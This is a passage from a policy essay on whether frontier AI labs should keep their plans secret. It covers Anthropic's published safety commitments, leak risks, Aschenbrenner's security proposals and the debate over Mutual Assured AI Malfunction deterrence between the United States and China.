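In a September essay that called for a slowdown (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), Amodei committed Anthropic to bringing in outside evaluators with access like that of employees. By November, the company had begun working with them, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A foreign analyst could therefore have learned of this plan for free and then watched Anthropic start to carry it out.

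Amodei had good reasons to publish: he wants other companies to copy Anthropic's safety practices and governments to pass similar laws, and neither can happen if the practices are secret. But by announcing that its security did not yet meet the standard it wanted for its next model, Anthropic also gave possible attackers a reason to act soon. The outside evaluators could also increase the number of people who know its plans. If they see what senior employees see, that number might rise from 20 to 30, and in the simple model the expected number of leaks by people would rise by half.

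A rival may not take a published plan at face value either. An official in Beijing might suspect that a lab that announces a delay is training in secret. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic was making several other sacrifices too, such as moving a significant number of researchers to safety work. Sacrifices are more convincing than words, because a lab that was only pretending would be less willing to make them. But outsiders would find it hard to check how many researchers had moved, which is one reason to let evaluators in.

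A lab can publish some of its plans and keep others secret. Anthropic, for example, could be open about its training schedule and say nothing about its dealings with the armed forces. During the Cold War, the United States published a good deal about its nuclear strategy while keeping its target lists secret. The danger is that the more a lab normally publishes, the more a gap would stand out to a rival. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov inferred that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because American physicists had stopped publishing on fission.

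### Whether AI projects should be secret

Experts disagree about whether secrecy is possible and whether it would make the world safer. Aschenbrenner thinks it is necessary and possible. In June 2024 he predicted that the American labs would leak the key breakthroughs behind AGI to China within 12 to 24 months unless their security improved. That period has passed and no such theft has become public, but this does not show that he was wrong.

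He thinks the labs would need the government's help to stop a determined Chinese effort. He wants data centres with no connection to outside networks, and researchers who have security clearances and work in rooms designed to prevent eavesdropping. War on the Rocks (2025), a security policy site, published a similar argument for military-grade protection. The article cited an attack that can reconstruct a small model's architecture from how much power its hardware uses.

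Aschenbrenner's proposals are mostly about weights and research know-how. The secure rooms and stricter vetting would probably protect plans too, though the extra officials involved could leak them. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects more broadly that treating AI as a national security contest helps create the dangerous world he describes. A rival that sees American labs come under military security may well assume they are building a weapon.

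In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take nearly the opposite view from Aschenbrenner. One of their headings is "Superpower-Proof Information Security Is Implausible". They expect the United States and China to be able to spy on each other's AI projects, and they think this could keep the peace. Neither country would try to gain a decisive advantage through AI, they think, because it would know that the other would notice and sabotage the project, with a cyberattack or, as a last resort, missiles. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

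Under MAIM, a leak can be useful because China would have less reason to attack an American lab if it could see that the lab was not close to a decisive advantage. If the lab hid everything, China would have to guess, and might overestimate the lab's progress out of fear.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the United States and China could not see each other's projects clearly enough for deterrence to work. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but a new training method may matter as much and is much harder to spot. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years. Progress could also be so fast that a spy's report would arrive too late.

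Overestimating or underestimating a rival's AI project could be very dangerous. In one of AI Frontiers' examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage what it thinks is a dangerous project, when China is only building a national cloud computing service. In another, American spies miss a powerful new model design and do nothing. The first mistake is mainly about intentions, which satellite images can't show. Someone who knew what China planned to do with the chips could have prevented it.

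Spying can make things worse too, because the access a country needs to watch a rival's project also lets it steal the technology. A government that discovers a Chinese hacker in a lab's network cannot easily tell whether the hacker was there to monitor the lab or to steal its technology.

Other critics, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that states could agree on when to act. *Refining MAIM*, from the AI safety institute MIRI, argues that the red lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that each side would have to believe that the other was prepared to act. A government cannot tell how far a rival's leaders would go just by observing the rival's data centres.

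More visibility could even make war more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that the United States or China would attack a nuclear-armed rival to stop its AI programme. But according to the paper, an attack would be more likely if one side could plainly see the other's AI going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. A leak then could cause the attack that Hendrycks and colleagues want to prevent. Earlier leaks seem safer, because both governments would still have time to talk.

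Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to critics, that capable countries would probably threaten to sabotage any AI project they saw as an imminent threat to their survival. They also claim that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them" (quoted in Patell and Guest), where ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far better than people at nearly everything. If they are right, a rival would respond to what a lab can build, whatever the lab intended, so the lab would gain little by keeping its intentions secret while its progress was visible. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about trust. They think a rival that is unsure about American intentions may need only partial reassurance to refrain from war.

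The dispute over MAIM makes it necessary to distinguish the threat of sabotage from the details of the plan. A secret threat cannot deter anyone, so a US government that wanted to discourage a Chinese project would have to make clear that it was willing to disable the data centres. It would still have to hide which software flaw it meant to use and when it meant to strike, because China could otherwise repair the flaw or disconnect the machines. A few people could keep those details secret for a short time. Secrecy would be much harder if the government wanted to maintain the threat for years, because the attackers would have to keep finding new flaws and bringing in new people to use them.
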